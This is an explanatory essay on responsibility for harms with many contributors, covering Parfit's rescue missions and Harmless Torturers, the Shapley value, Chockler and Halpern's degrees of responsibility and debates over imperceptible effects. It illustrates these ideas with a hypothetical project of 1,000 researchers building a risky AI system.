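# Responsibility for a catastrophe that thousands help to cause

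## What does it mean to be responsible for a catastrophe that thousands help to cause?

In moral philosophy and law, shared harm is a bad outcome that many people bring about together, although no one person's part seems big enough to matter. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the example of a lake on which many people fish for a living. Anyone who overfishes gains some extra fish and barely reduces what each of the others can catch. They all overfish, and after a few seasons they cannot feed themselves or their children.

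AI development might turn out to have the same structure. Thousands of people might help build a very capable AI system that could replace humanity, meaning that people die out and AI systems carry on without them. Some would design the model, and others would write the code that trains it, test it or keep the computers running. No one on the staff would decide whether the system replaces humanity, and the work would go on if any one person resigned. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses an established name for this difficulty, the "problem of many hands". So many people influence an AI system that it becomes extremely hard to trace responsibility to any one of them accurately or fairly.

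Each contributor might bear a fraction of the responsibility, all of it, or none. On the first view, the contributors split the responsibility, so with thousands of them each part is tiny. On the second, anyone who knowingly took part is responsible for the entire catastrophe, no matter how many others did too. On the third, no contributor is responsible, because the catastrophe would have happened anyway.

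People who answer "none" usually rely on the inefficacy argument, which holds that an act cannot be wrong because of its results if the results would be just as bad without it. Many of them are not philosophers. Richard Yetter Chappell (2021) observes in *Parfit's Ethics* that people routinely excuse their own inaction on climate change or failing democracies by saying that one person can't make a difference.

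### Four questions behind one word

The question is hard partly because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several of them, and Porter and colleagues adapt his list for AI. They separate causal responsibility (being a cause of something), role-responsibility (having the tasks and duties that go with a position), legal liability (being open to punishment or to a demand for compensation) and moral responsibility (being the author of something and, if one fell short, deserving blame for it). For a harm with thousands of contributors, four plainer questions cover most of these meanings: who caused it, who is to blame, who owes repair, and what reason does a person have now not to take part? The last question is wider than role-responsibility, since someone who has not yet accepted the job can ask it too.

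To cause something, as Porter and colleagues define it, a person need only be one cause among many, and possibly a minor one. They suggest a test from legal theory called NESS, for "Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that are together enough to bring about the outcome, and the set would not be enough without it. A dropped match, dry straw and air are together enough for a fire, so the match and the straw are both causes, even though nobody blames the straw.

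In Porter and colleagues' account, a person deserves blame for an outcome only if she was a cause of it, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. She must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. Blame may also depend on luck. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft that revises parts of his book, Parfit (1988) describes running upstairs after leaving a baby in the bath. If the baby is all right, he feels that he has merely been negligent, but if it has drowned, he feels that he has done a terrible thing. On what he calls the Causal View, this feeling is correct, because blame depends partly on the harm that a person actually did. On the Kantian View, blame depends only on what the person intended and tried to do.

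Parfit sided with the Kantian View, although he did not believe in desert at all. He held that if desert existed, it could not depend on luck. The dispute matters for anyone who takes part in something risky. If a project has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster, the Kantian View presumably makes its staff equally blameworthy whether or not the disaster happens.

A party can owe repair for damage that nobody was to blame for. In November 1905 a steamship had come to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, to unload its cargo when a violent storm shut boats in the harbour for two days. The crew kept the ship tied up, and the wind repeatedly knocked it against the dock. Petersen, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, a short brief of the case, reports that the crew's care was undisputed but that a jury still awarded the dock's owners $500. The Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld the award in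 *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), although prudent seamanship had required the ship's master to stay at the dock. The master helped to cause the damage but was not to blame for it, and the shipping company still had to pay for it.

A reason for acting now also differs from a verdict after the event, because the person choosing does not yet know how things will turn out. Parfit gives the example of ten miners trapped by rising floodwater in one of two shafts, each equally likely. A rescuer has time to close only one of three gates. The first would save all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, the second would do the reverse, and the third would save nine wherever they are. She should close the third, because each of the others would save only five on average. Yet she knows that one of the others would save all ten, and if she knew which, she ought to close that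 one instead. Anyone deciding whether to work on a risky technology also has to choose without full knowledge.

### Thresholds, spare causes and effects that nobody notices

A few terms describe how one person's contribution relates to a joint result. Suppose a town holds a referendum on a new bridge, and the proposal passes if at least 501 people vote for it. The *threshold* is the number of contributions at which the outcome occurs, in this case 501. If exactly 501 people vote yes, each of their votes is *pivotal*, because the proposal would have failed without it. If 600 people vote yes, none of their votes is pivotal. The 99 votes above the threshold form a *buffer*, so the proposal would still have passed if any one supporter had not voted.

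A person's *marginal difference* is the gap between what happened and what would have happened if she alone had acted differently. Suppose a bridge will be built if at least 501 people vote for it. If exactly 501 do, each supporter's marginal difference is the whole bridge, because it would not be built without her vote. If 600 do, each supporter's marginal difference is zero, because the bridge would be built anyway.

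*Overdetermination* means that an outcome has more causes than it needs, so it would still have occurred if any one of them had been absent. Parfit's example is a pair of gunmen who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. The 600 yes votes overdetermine the bridge in the same way. In another of Parfit's examples, people overdetermine the damage to a lawn by walking across it when more than enough others are already doing so.

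*Pre-emption* is easy to confuse with this. In pre-emption, one person's act brings about what someone else's act would otherwise have brought about. Suppose two equally good chemists apply to a cigarette company, and the one it hires develops the new cigarette. The other applicant would have developed it if she had turned the job down, but he goes home and causes nothing, whereas both gunmen fire. In Parfit's example, one man tricks a victim into drinking a poison that kills within minutes, and a second man kills the victim before the poison has any effect. Still, as with each gunman, the result would have been much the same without the hired chemist or the second killer.

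An *imperceptible effect* is an effect on a person too small for that person to notice. A driver in a large city who never repairs the device that cleans his car's exhaust adds a little dirt to the air that millions of people breathe, and none of them could tell. Parfit counts a harm as perceptible if the person notices it, even if its cause stays hidden. For example, a dose of radiation may give somebody cancer many years later, and the patient notices the cancer even if nobody ever learns where it came from. The driver's case also differs from the referendum, because his exhaust does change the air very slightly, while one yes vote out of 600 does not change the result.

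Often a person cannot know her marginal difference in advance, but she can work out an *expected difference* by multiplying each possible marginal difference by its probability and adding the results. In Parfit's example, an act has a 50% chance of saving twenty people and a 20% chance of causing five deaths. The expected gain is half of twenty minus a fifth of five, or nine lives.

### The thousand-researcher project

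Rival views about shared harm are easier to compare on a single case with fixed numbers. In the thousand-researcher project, 1,000 researchers work on an AI system that any 700 of them could finish. Once finished, the system has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. If fewer than 700 people work on it, it is never built and the danger never arises.

These numbers are stipulated and are not estimates of how many people a real laboratory needs or how dangerous AI is. The case measures the loss in deaths only because deaths can be added up. Someone might reasonably think that the end of humanity would be worse than 8 billion separate deaths, since it would also prevent every later generation from existing. The case also leaves out the promised benefits of a real project and treats the researchers as interchangeable, which real researchers are not.

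The expected loss from the finished system is 10% of 8 billion lives, or 800 million. What one researcher can do about it depends entirely on how many others are working.

| Researchers at work | Chance of catastrophe | Effect if one of them leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | None: 999 remain |
| 701 | 10% | None: 700 remain |
| 700 | 10% | The chance falls to zero |
| 699 | Zero | None: the project was already short |

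The threshold is 700 researchers, so when all 1,000 are working the buffer is 300, and it would take 301 resignations to stop the project. A researcher who resigns alone makes a marginal difference of zero, and if she is certain that the other 999 will stay, her expected difference is also zero. If exactly 700 were working, her resignation would prevent an expected 800 million deaths, even though her work may be the same in both situations.

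If the catastrophe happens, all 1,000 researchers will have caused it, according to the NESS test. Any researcher and any 699 of her colleagues are enough to finish the system, and without her they are one short. But the researchers would not all be equally to blame. Someone who knew about the 10% risk and could easily have worked elsewhere might be to blame, but someone whose employer had convincingly lied to her about the risk would not be, although she was just as much a cause.

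Repair would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Porter and colleagues explain that liability begins only once actual harm has occurred, and by then there would be no one to compensate, no court to order compensation and no researcher to pay it. (Repair matters a great deal after a smaller disaster, which leaves survivors who can sue.) Nobody would be left to blame anyone either, even if some of the dead deserved it. The question about present choices is therefore the most important of the four. Each researcher can ask now, while the answer might still help 8 billion people, what reason she has not to take part.

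### Five mistakes in moral mathematics

Anyone who tries to answer that question has to do some arithmetic with lives, numbers of people and probabilities. Parfit thought that people commonly get it wrong, and in a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" he named five errors:

1. The share-of-the-total view, on which each member of a group produces an equal part of what the group produces.
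2. Ignoring the effects of sets of acts, and looking only at what each single act does.
3. Ignoring small chances.
4. Ignoring small effects on very large numbers of people.
5. Ignoring imperceptible effects on very large numbers of people.

By the time of his 1988 draft, Parfit no longer accepted the whole list. He had decided that his claim about sets of acts was itself mistaken, and that people need to consider only the effects of single acts.

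## Can responsibility be divided into shares?

The share-of-the-total view, the first mistake on Parfit's list, is also the most natural way to think about a joint result. If ten friends push a car out of a ditch, each seems to have done a tenth of the work. On this view, each researcher in the thousand-researcher project is responsible for a thousandth of the expected loss of 800 million lives, or 800,000 expected deaths.

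The main attraction of these shares is that they add up to the total harm. A thousand shares of 800,000 expected deaths make 800 million, so no death is counted twice. Marginal differences don't add up to the total. With all 1,000 researchers at work they sum to zero, and with exactly 700 they sum to 560 billion expected deaths, seventy times the number of people in the example.

People also have to divide credit and costs somehow. Several polluters may have to split a clean-up bill, and a charity may want to tell its donors what their money achieved. A blog post, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), quotes the philosopher Leif Wenar, who doubts that someone who donates a mosquito net deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy's life. Other people developed the net, and the boy's mother chose to trust the aid workers and use it.

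### Parfit's two rescue missions

Parfit tested the view with his First Rescue Mission, in which floodwater has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all the miners. Four people will do this whatever a fifth person, here called Ann, decides. Ann can join them, or she can go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself.

If Ann joins, five people save a hundred, so her share is twenty lives. Twenty is more than ten, so the share-of-the-total view implies that she should go to the platform, even though her help isn't needed there. The ten people would then die. If she went to them instead, 110 people would live rather than 100.

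One might try to repair the view by subtracting from Ann's share whatever her joining takes from the others. Without her, each of the four rescuers has a share of 25 lives. With her, each has 20, so her joining reduces their combined share by 20. Subtracting this loss from her own share of 20 leaves zero, so the revised view correctly implies that she should help the ten people instead.

The revised view still fails in the Second Rescue Mission. Ann is one of only four people who could stand on the platform, and the hundred will die unless all four do. If she goes elsewhere, she can save fifty people alone. Her share of the joint rescue would be only 25 lives, so the revised view tells her to leave, and fifty people live instead of a hundred.

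To get this case right, Ann also has to count what she adds to the others' shares. Without her the other three save nobody, and with her each has a share of 25, so she adds 75 to their shares. With her own 25, her total is 100. But the same sum gives 100 to each of the other three, so the four get credit for 400 lives when they saved only 100. Parfit was happy with that result because he thought each of them really does save a hundred people, with the help of the others. He also saw that this method no longer divides anything into shares and amounts to a much simpler rule, which is to do whatever leads to the most lives being saved.

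Chappell agrees that dividing by the size of the group adds no moral insight. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives another reason to doubt that it does. Suppose you can pay $100 for either a person or a robot to deliver life-saving medicine. The patient lives either way, but on the share-of-the-total view, paying for the robot is twice as good, because you don't share the credit with it.

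A researcher in the thousand-researcher project would go just as wrong if she treated her 800,000 expected deaths as the number that she could prevent by resigning. With all 1,000 at work that number is zero, and with exactly 700 it is 800 million, although her equal share would then be only about 1.14 million. (If she doesn't know how many are working, she needs her expected difference, which is not a share either.)

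### Paying and blaming

Ann's cases are about deciding what to do, which is a different task from dividing credit afterwards. A reader made this point in a comment on *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, saying that Wenar was discussing how to split a fixed amount of credit, while Parfit was looking for a rule for making decisions.

Parfit's own discussion is compatible with the distinction. He imagines that he can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and that someone else will certainly save the life if he doesn't. He concludes that he ought to save the arm, but accepts that if he saved the life, people would ordinarily say that he had benefited that person. He objects to using this ordinary sense of "benefit" to decide what to do.

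Suppose the mine's owner offers a $10,000 reward to the people who saved the miners. If five people stood on the platform in the first mission, none of them made a marginal difference, so an owner who paid by marginal difference could keep the money. Under the same rule, each of the four people in the second mission could demand the full $10,000. An equal split would give each person $2,000 in the first mission and $2,500 in the second. The owner could also divide the money by effort or need, but the shares would still have to add up to $10,000. Parfit's missions are therefore no objection to dividing rewards or bills into shares.

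Blame is different because it doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If two gunmen murder someone together, it would be odd to give each of them half the blame that a lone murderer deserves. It would be odder still if they could reduce their blame to a tenth each by inviting eight friends to shoot as well. Similarly, if the company in the thousand-researcher project hired another 1,000 researchers, each person's share would fall from 800,000 expected deaths to 400,000, even though the danger was the same and the original staff were doing the same work with the same knowledge.

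A defender of shares could reasonably reply that they measure only causal responsibility, and that blame also depends on what people knew and intended. But equal shares are a crude measure even of causal responsibility, since some contributors matter much more than others.

### The Shapley value

Suppose a smaller project needs its leader and at least one engineer, and has two engineers. An equal split gives each of the three people a third of the responsibility, although the project could lose one engineer and still go ahead, but would stop without the leader. Dividing responsibility by marginal difference gives the leader all of it and the engineers none, although the leader couldn't have built anything alone.

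The American game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised a measure that falls between these. Imagine that the people join one at a time, and credit each person with whatever their arrival adds. Then average the results over every possible order of joining. In symbols, person *i*'s Shapley value is:

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of people, S is any group that does not include *i*, and *s* is the size of S. v(S) is what S could achieve by itself, so the second bracket is what *i* adds by joining. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible arrival orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. The sum covers every group S that does not include *i*.

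Three people can arrive in six orders. In two of these orders the leader comes first, and the engineer who comes second completes the project. In the other four, at least one engineer is already there, so the leader completes it. The leader's value is therefore 2/3, and each engineer's is 1/6. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gets the same figures for an organisation with one job and two equally good applicants. With a third applicant, the organisation's value rises to 3/4.

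Sempere lists four properties that together single out this formula. The values add up to the total, equal contributors get equal values, the value for two tasks together is the sum of the values for each, and someone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing. The last property can't be derived from the other three, although Sempere suggests it could be. An equal split among everyone has the first three properties, yet it gives a bystander who adds nothing as much as the leader.

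Suppose the project's 1,000 researchers enter the building in a random order. The 700th to enter makes the system possible, and each researcher is equally likely to be 700th. Each one's Shapley value is therefore 1/1,000 of the total, or 800,000 expected deaths, the same as under the equal split. It would also be 1/1,000 if the project needed only one researcher, or all of them. When the contributors are interchangeable, the Shapley value does not depend on the size of the buffer.

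Sempere applies the Shapley value to a similar harm. Ten people each make a copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and release it to the public. The first release does all the damage. None of the ten makes a marginal difference, because the other nine would have released it anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each of them responsibility for a tenth of the damage.

### How far each person is from being pivotal

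Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that does depend on the buffer. They start from an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, each voter seems less responsible for the victory than if the result had been 6–5. Their degree of responsibility is:

1 / (k + 1)

A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. In a 6–5 vote, the outcome already depends on each of the winner's supporters, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides first, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Anyone who was not a cause has a degree of 0.

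In the thousand-researcher project, 300 of a researcher's colleagues would have to leave before the project depended on her, so her degree of responsibility is 1/301. It would be 1/2 if 701 people were working and 1 if 700 were.

| Measure | One of 1,000 researchers | Leader | Each of two engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal difference | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal share | 1/1,000 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/1,000 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
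| Degree of responsibility | 1/301 | 1 | 1/2 |

These degrees can't be used as shares, because they don't add up to 1. The 1,000 researchers' degrees total about 3.3, and those of the leader and the two engineers total 2. A court that used them to divide a bill would collect more than three times the damage from the researchers. The degrees alone are also a poor guide to blame, because they fall as more people join. If a company with exactly 700 researchers hired one more, it would halve everybody's degree of responsibility.

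Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility, using a degree of blame that depends on what the person believed before acting. To calculate it, they take her degree of responsibility in each situation she thought possible, multiply it by the probability she gave that situation, and add up the results. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

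Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that 700 or 1,000 people are working, including herself. Her degree of blame for the finished system is half of 1 plus half of 1/301, or about 0.5. Because the catastrophe has only a 10% chance of following, her degree of blame for it is about 0.05. If her employer had convinced her that the system was harmless, her degree of blame for the catastrophe would be zero. But Chockler and Halpern also allow blame to be based on what a person should have known instead of what she believed, and give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for a well-documented side effect.

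Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that moral judgements must consider a person's intentions and alternatives, and that their definitions omit both. They also suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for degree of responsibility. A sole voter who decides a 1–0 election gets a degree of 1, and so does each of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election. The hundred voters might fairly object that they shared responsibility for the result. The Shapley value would give each of them 1/100, because the winner needed all hundred votes.

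### Does causation come in degrees?

None of these measures uses the size of a person's contribution. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a porch that can hold 999 pounds of garbage but collapses under 1,000. One person dumped 900 pounds and another dumped 100. Their measure gives both people the same score, as do the equal split and the Shapley value, because the porch would have stood if either load had been missing. Yet many people would say the person who dumped 900 pounds did more to make the porch collapse.

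Whether responsibility can be divided into shares depends on whether one thing can be more of a cause than another. The NESS test, as Porter and colleagues use it, gives only a yes or a no. In *Degrees of Causation* (2009), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees tried to derive degrees from the same test. Roughly, they count how often each person is a necessary element of a sufficient set and compare the counts. Everyone in the thousand-researcher project would get the same count, because the researchers are interchangeable. In *Partial Liability* (2017), Alex Kaiserman started from the idea that causes contribute by degrees and argued that a wrongdoer should pay for a loss only to the degree that his wrongdoing contributed to it.

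Other philosophers are less confident. Sara Bernstein argued in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* (2017) that the leading theories of causation do not capture the causal differences that matter when we judge people. Carolina Sartorio, in *More of a Cause?* (2020), doubted that causation comes in degrees at all. If Sartorio is right, each of the 1,000 researchers is simply a cause of the catastrophe, and 1/1,000 does not describe how much of a cause any of them is. People could still agree to use that fraction to split a bill, as friends do at a restaurant without working out who ate what.

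### The dispute in effective altruism

Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited time and money. Some want to measure their impact by marginal difference and others by the Shapley value. Sempere argues for the Shapley value with the case of Alice and Bob, who each have $1,000 to donate. They could together fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10.

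If both donors fund the joint project, each makes a marginal difference of 15 units, because the project would fail if either donation were missing. Funding a separate project makes a difference of only 10. So if both try to make the biggest marginal difference, they may end up with 15 units when they could have had 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so choosing by Shapley value would lead them to the better result. Another post, *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations where people cooperate.

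*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* defends marginal difference against cases like this one. Suppose each of the four people in the Second Rescue Mission could save fifty others alone. Together they would save 100 people, and separately they would save 200. If the other three would also go off alone when Ann does, her leaving results in 200 people being saved, so by marginal difference she should leave. If the other three will stand on the platform whatever she does, joining them saves 100 people and leaving saves only fifty, so she should join. On this defence, people go wrong only when they fail to work out what the others would do.

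The Effective Altruism Forum post *counterfactual credit assignment* has an example that casts some doubt on whether responsibility can be divided into shares. Alice and Bob can each press a green button, which saves two chickens, or a red button, which saves three chickens in total but only if they both press it. Alice goes first and is almost sure that Bob will press red, so she presses red to save three chickens rather than two. Bob sees this and presses red for the same reason. They save three chickens when they could have saved four by both pressing green. Alice predicted badly, because Bob would have had no reason to press red if she had pressed green.

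But if they pressed at the same moment, each rightly expecting the other to press red, neither could have done better alone. Parfit called such cases co-ordination problems. In 1984 he answered that people should also ask what their group could achieve and persuade the others to do it if they can, which doesn't require anyone to divide the credit.

Calculated in the simplest way, the Shapley value also gives the wrong answer about where Ann should go in both of Parfit's missions. It credits her with 20 lives for joining the first and 25 for joining the second, just as the share-of-the-total view does. Sempere calculates it more carefully, counting what each party could have done elsewhere. In the second mission, Ann then adds 50 lives in the three quarters of orders where she arrives before the team is complete, and 100 in the quarter where she arrives last. Her average is 62.5, more than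 the 50 she would get for leaving, so she correctly joins. But to calculate this she must already know that joining saves 100 people and leaving saves 50, which is enough to decide without the Shapley value.

A donor who compares charities by Shapley value can also misjudge them. Sempere imagines that saving a life requires a $5,000 donation and the help of three other parties. The donor's Shapley value is a quarter of a life, so saving a whole life seems to cost $20,000. If a hundred parties were necessary, it would seem to cost $500,000, even though in both cases one more $5,000 donation would save one more person.

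The values also depend on how one counts the parties. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates three million people, and a small charity gets another 500,000 vaccinated by sending reminders. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary.

The same thing happens in the thousand-researcher project if it also needs one investor. The investor completes the project whenever he arrives after at least 700 researchers, which happens in 301 out of every 1,001 orders, so his share is about 30% of the total. Each researcher's value then falls from 800,000 expected deaths to about 559,000, although her work and the danger have not changed.

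## Can an effect too small to notice be wrong?

A person can't work out what difference her own act makes from her share of a joint harm, and sometimes that difference is too small for anyone to notice. The fifth mistake on Parfit's list is to ignore such differences even when they affect very large numbers of people. He illustrated it with a group of torturers, and McMahan (2021) retells the example with exact numbers in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*.

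At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim. When a torturer presses his button, his victim receives a thousand electric shocks at once, and they last for eight hours. The victim couldn't notice any one of these shocks alone, but together they are agony.

Then the buttons are changed so that each one sends a single shock to each of the thousand victims. All the torturers press their buttons, so every victim still receives a thousand shocks and suffers as much as before. But no single torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called them the Harmless Torturers and thought they act just as wrongly as they did before. Anyone who ignores unnoticeable effects would have to say that the new buttons made their acts harmless.

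Parfit's Drops of Water has the same structure, but with a benefit in place of a harm. In Barnett's version, in *No Free Lunch*, 10,000 men lie in the desert in terrible thirst, and 10,000 helpers have a pint of water each. The helpers can pour their pints into a cart that will take the water to the men, who will each get an equal share. One pint adds a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, to each man's share. No man would notice it, but if every helper keeps her pint for that reason, the men get nothing.

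Parfit also imagined a helper who arrives when the cart is already full, so adding her pint would only make water spill over the side. She has no reason to pour it in, because the men would receive just as much water without it.

Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives a more familiar example. Thousands of factories release a poison through tall smokestacks, and the wind scatters it so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. One molecule seems to make no difference to anyone's health, but the molecules from all the factories make many people ill. Kagan points out that this is awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. The pollution is wrong because of its results, yet each factory owner can apparently say that his own pollution had no bad results.

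### Two explanations and a torturer's nephew

Parfit considered two explanations of why each Harmless Torturer acts wrongly. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer adds a little pain to a thousand people, and these small pains add up to a great deal of suffering. The second is that each torturer belongs to a group that together inflicts agony on a thousand people, which makes his act wrong whether or not his own press makes anybody's pain worse.

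To test these explanations, Parfit imagined someone who adds the same shock without belonging to the group. The torturers are on holiday, and one of them lets his innocent nephew try the machine. A short circuit caused by lightning has left the machine half-primed, as it would be on a working day after half the torturers had pressed their buttons. If the nephew presses a button, he will increase each victim's painful stimulus by the same unnoticeable amount as a torturer would.

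Many people think the nephew would do nothing wrong. If they are right, the first explanation fails, because his press has the same effects as a torturer's. Parfit thought the nephew would be acting wrongly. He couldn't see why it should matter whether lightning or other people had primed the machine. Similarly, if a helper finds some water already in the cart, her reason to add her pint is the same whether that water came from other helpers or from a rain gutter.

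Parfit took some time to settle on this answer. According to McMahan, Parfit recommended the group explanation in the first printing of *Reasons and Persons* because fewer people would dispute it, although he himself believed in unnoticeable harms. In a later printing he said he preferred to appeal to the effects of single acts. This fits his wider change of mind about sets of acts.

Another difficulty with the group explanation is deciding who belongs to the group. Suppose one torturer's button isn't connected to anything. He may deserve blame for trying, but he isn't one of the people who cause the agony. The obvious reason is that his press adds nothing to it. But that implies each of the other presses adds something, which is the first explanation again. Parfit made this point in his 1988 draft and concluded that the group explanation depends on the one it was supposed to replace.

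*Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) gives a third answer. It argues that people act wrongly when they ignore the risk that their act will combine with others to have a noticeable effect, even though nobody would notice their act if all the others stayed the same.

Parfit thought that equally wrong acts can deserve different amounts of blame. A soldier who kills civilians with a bayonet shows a worse character than a bomber who knowingly kills them from above the clouds, although his act is no worse. Similarly, some newly recruited Harmless Torturers might have refused to torment one person each. Because people's sympathy responds poorly to tiny effects, Parfit suggested imagining the same total effect falling on a single person. A driver with a dirty exhaust could imagine all of his pollution going into one neighbour's lungs.

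### Must some press make a difference?

The first explanation requires that pain can get worse without the victim noticing. Chappell argues that this is possible even if pain is simply what the victim feels, because how a pain feels is different from what she believes about it. She has to rely on memory to compare her pain now with her pain a moment ago, and memory doesn't keep every detail. Her pain could therefore feel slightly worse without her realising it.

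Chappell also offers a short proof that at least one press must change how the victim feels. Suppose the torturers press one after another, and she feels fine before the first press but is in agony after the thousandth. If no press changed how she felt, she would still feel fine at the end. Chappell credits this argument to Kagan, and notes that Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy made a similar observation in 1997 about a man who tortures himself in tiny steps.

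Some arithmetic gives the average size of the change. Let p(*k*) be one victim's pain after *k* presses. Then:

[p(1) − p(0)] + [p(2) − p(1)] + … + [p(1,000) − p(999)] = p(1,000) − p(0)

Each bracket on the left is the pain one press adds to one victim. The terms in between cancel, so the thousand additions sum to that victim's entire torture, and the average addition is a thousandth of it. Each press affects a thousand victims, so on average it adds as much pain as fully torturing one person, which is what each torturer did with his old button.

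The average harm per press needn't equal the harm that any particular press does. The last hundred presses might hurt far more than the first nine hundred, or only every tenth press might change anything. A torturer who thinks his press is equally likely to come anywhere in the series should expect it to do the average amount of harm. But if he knows that the other 999 will all press, he needs to know how much harm the thousandth press adds, which may differ from the average.

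### Heaps and pain

In a 2011 reply to Kagan, *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky objected that the step argument relies on an old puzzle, the sorites paradox. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. It would follow that a million grains aren't a heap either. This is plainly false, but philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, and many don't accept that some particular grain makes the heap.

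Barnett divides Nefsky's reply into two parts. The first addresses the direct argument that if no step made the suffering worse, the suffering would be no worse at the end. Nefsky answers that someone could use the same reasoning to argue that a heap begins at an exact number of grains. The argument is presented as a simple proof, but it assumes a disputed answer to the paradox of the heap.

Nefsky next criticizes a version of the argument that relies on what the victim says. If an experimenter asks the victim after every press whether she is in pain, her answer must change at some point, because she says no at the beginning and yes at the end. Nefsky asks why anyone should treat these answers as perfect indicators of what the victim feels. A person who rates her pain at six and then at seven may have felt the same both times and changed her mind about the number.

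Gunnemyr (2024) observes in *Making a vague difference* that these objections weaken the proof without showing that its conclusion is false. Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On that theory, some press does make the victim's suffering worse, although nobody can tell which. Others think that "some grain makes the heap" is true even though it isn't true of any grain in particular, and they could say the same about the presses.

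The comparison with a heap also helps Parfit in one way. Every grain makes a pile bigger, even if no single grain turns it into a heap. Similarly, every press might add a little pain, even if no single press turns discomfort into agony. The blurred boundary of "agony" wouldn't matter then, because the victims would be worse off wherever it was. But this depends on whether pain builds up like sand, in amounts that exist whether or not anyone notices them, and that is still disputed.

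Nefsky also doubts whether such small amounts would matter much. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post, reports her scepticism about reasons that rest on "a chance at making only a very tiny difference". But each torturer makes his tiny difference to a thousand people, so if the averaging argument is correct, the total is not tiny.

### The travellers on the staircase

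Barnett tries to avoid the sorites paradox. He starts from the claim that one drop of water more or less can never change how much a thirsty person suffers, and shows that, if it were true, we could relieve suffering without making anyone worse off.

Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each of its 10,000 steps. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the one on the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. The traveller on the first step proposes that everyone else move down one step while she goes to the top. Each of the others loses only one drop, so by the original claim none of them suffers more. She gains almost a pint. The move therefore reduces the travellers' total suffering.

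Yet the staircase seems no better than before. It has the same canteens and one traveller per step, and Barnett allows that the travellers might be perfect clones who feel thirst identically. After 10,000 such moves, everyone is back where she started, although every move was supposed to reduce the total suffering. The natural conclusion is that losing a drop does make people suffer more, and that the losses of the 9,999 balance the gain of the one.

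The staircase argument assumes very little about pain. It needs only the principle that if one person suffers much less and nobody suffers more, there is less suffering in total. Barnett's first version started from the best possible way of sharing out 5,000 pints, but someone who thinks suffering can't be measured precisely might deny that there is a best way. An opponent could still reject the staircase argument by denying that comparisons of suffering have to be consistent from one move to the next, but that is a lot to give up just to maintain that a drop of water doesn't matter.

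A drop might make a difference and still matter less than its size suggests. Barnett considers the idea that giving one person a full pint is morally better than giving 10,000 people a drop each, even if both acts relieve the same amount of suffering. Suppose Zoe will get either an empty canteen or a full one. If she gets the full one, 10,000 other travellers will each get one drop less. Both arrangements use the same canteens, so it seems odd to say that one is better. One possible answer is that Zoe has a much stronger claim because she has much more at stake, and that claims to a single drop are too weak to count against hers. On that view, the answer depends on how much each person could gain or lose, rather than on the totals alone.

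### Kristin Shrader-Frechette's objections

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees with Parfit that people shouldn't ignore acts like those of the Harmless Torturers. But she doubts that unnoticeable pains are the right way to explain why.

Shrader-Frechette first objects to a step in Parfit's argument for pains too small to notice. A thirsty man might say, each time he imagined one more drop of water, that his thirst would be at least as bad as before. Chained together, these comparisons imply that his thirst would be at least as bad after a full pint as after a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that the man must be wrong about some of the comparisons. Shrader-Frechette asks how anyone could know that "at least as bad as" holds along a chain if people can be wrong about their own pain. There is no standard pain to compare others with,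 as there is for circles and other shapes.

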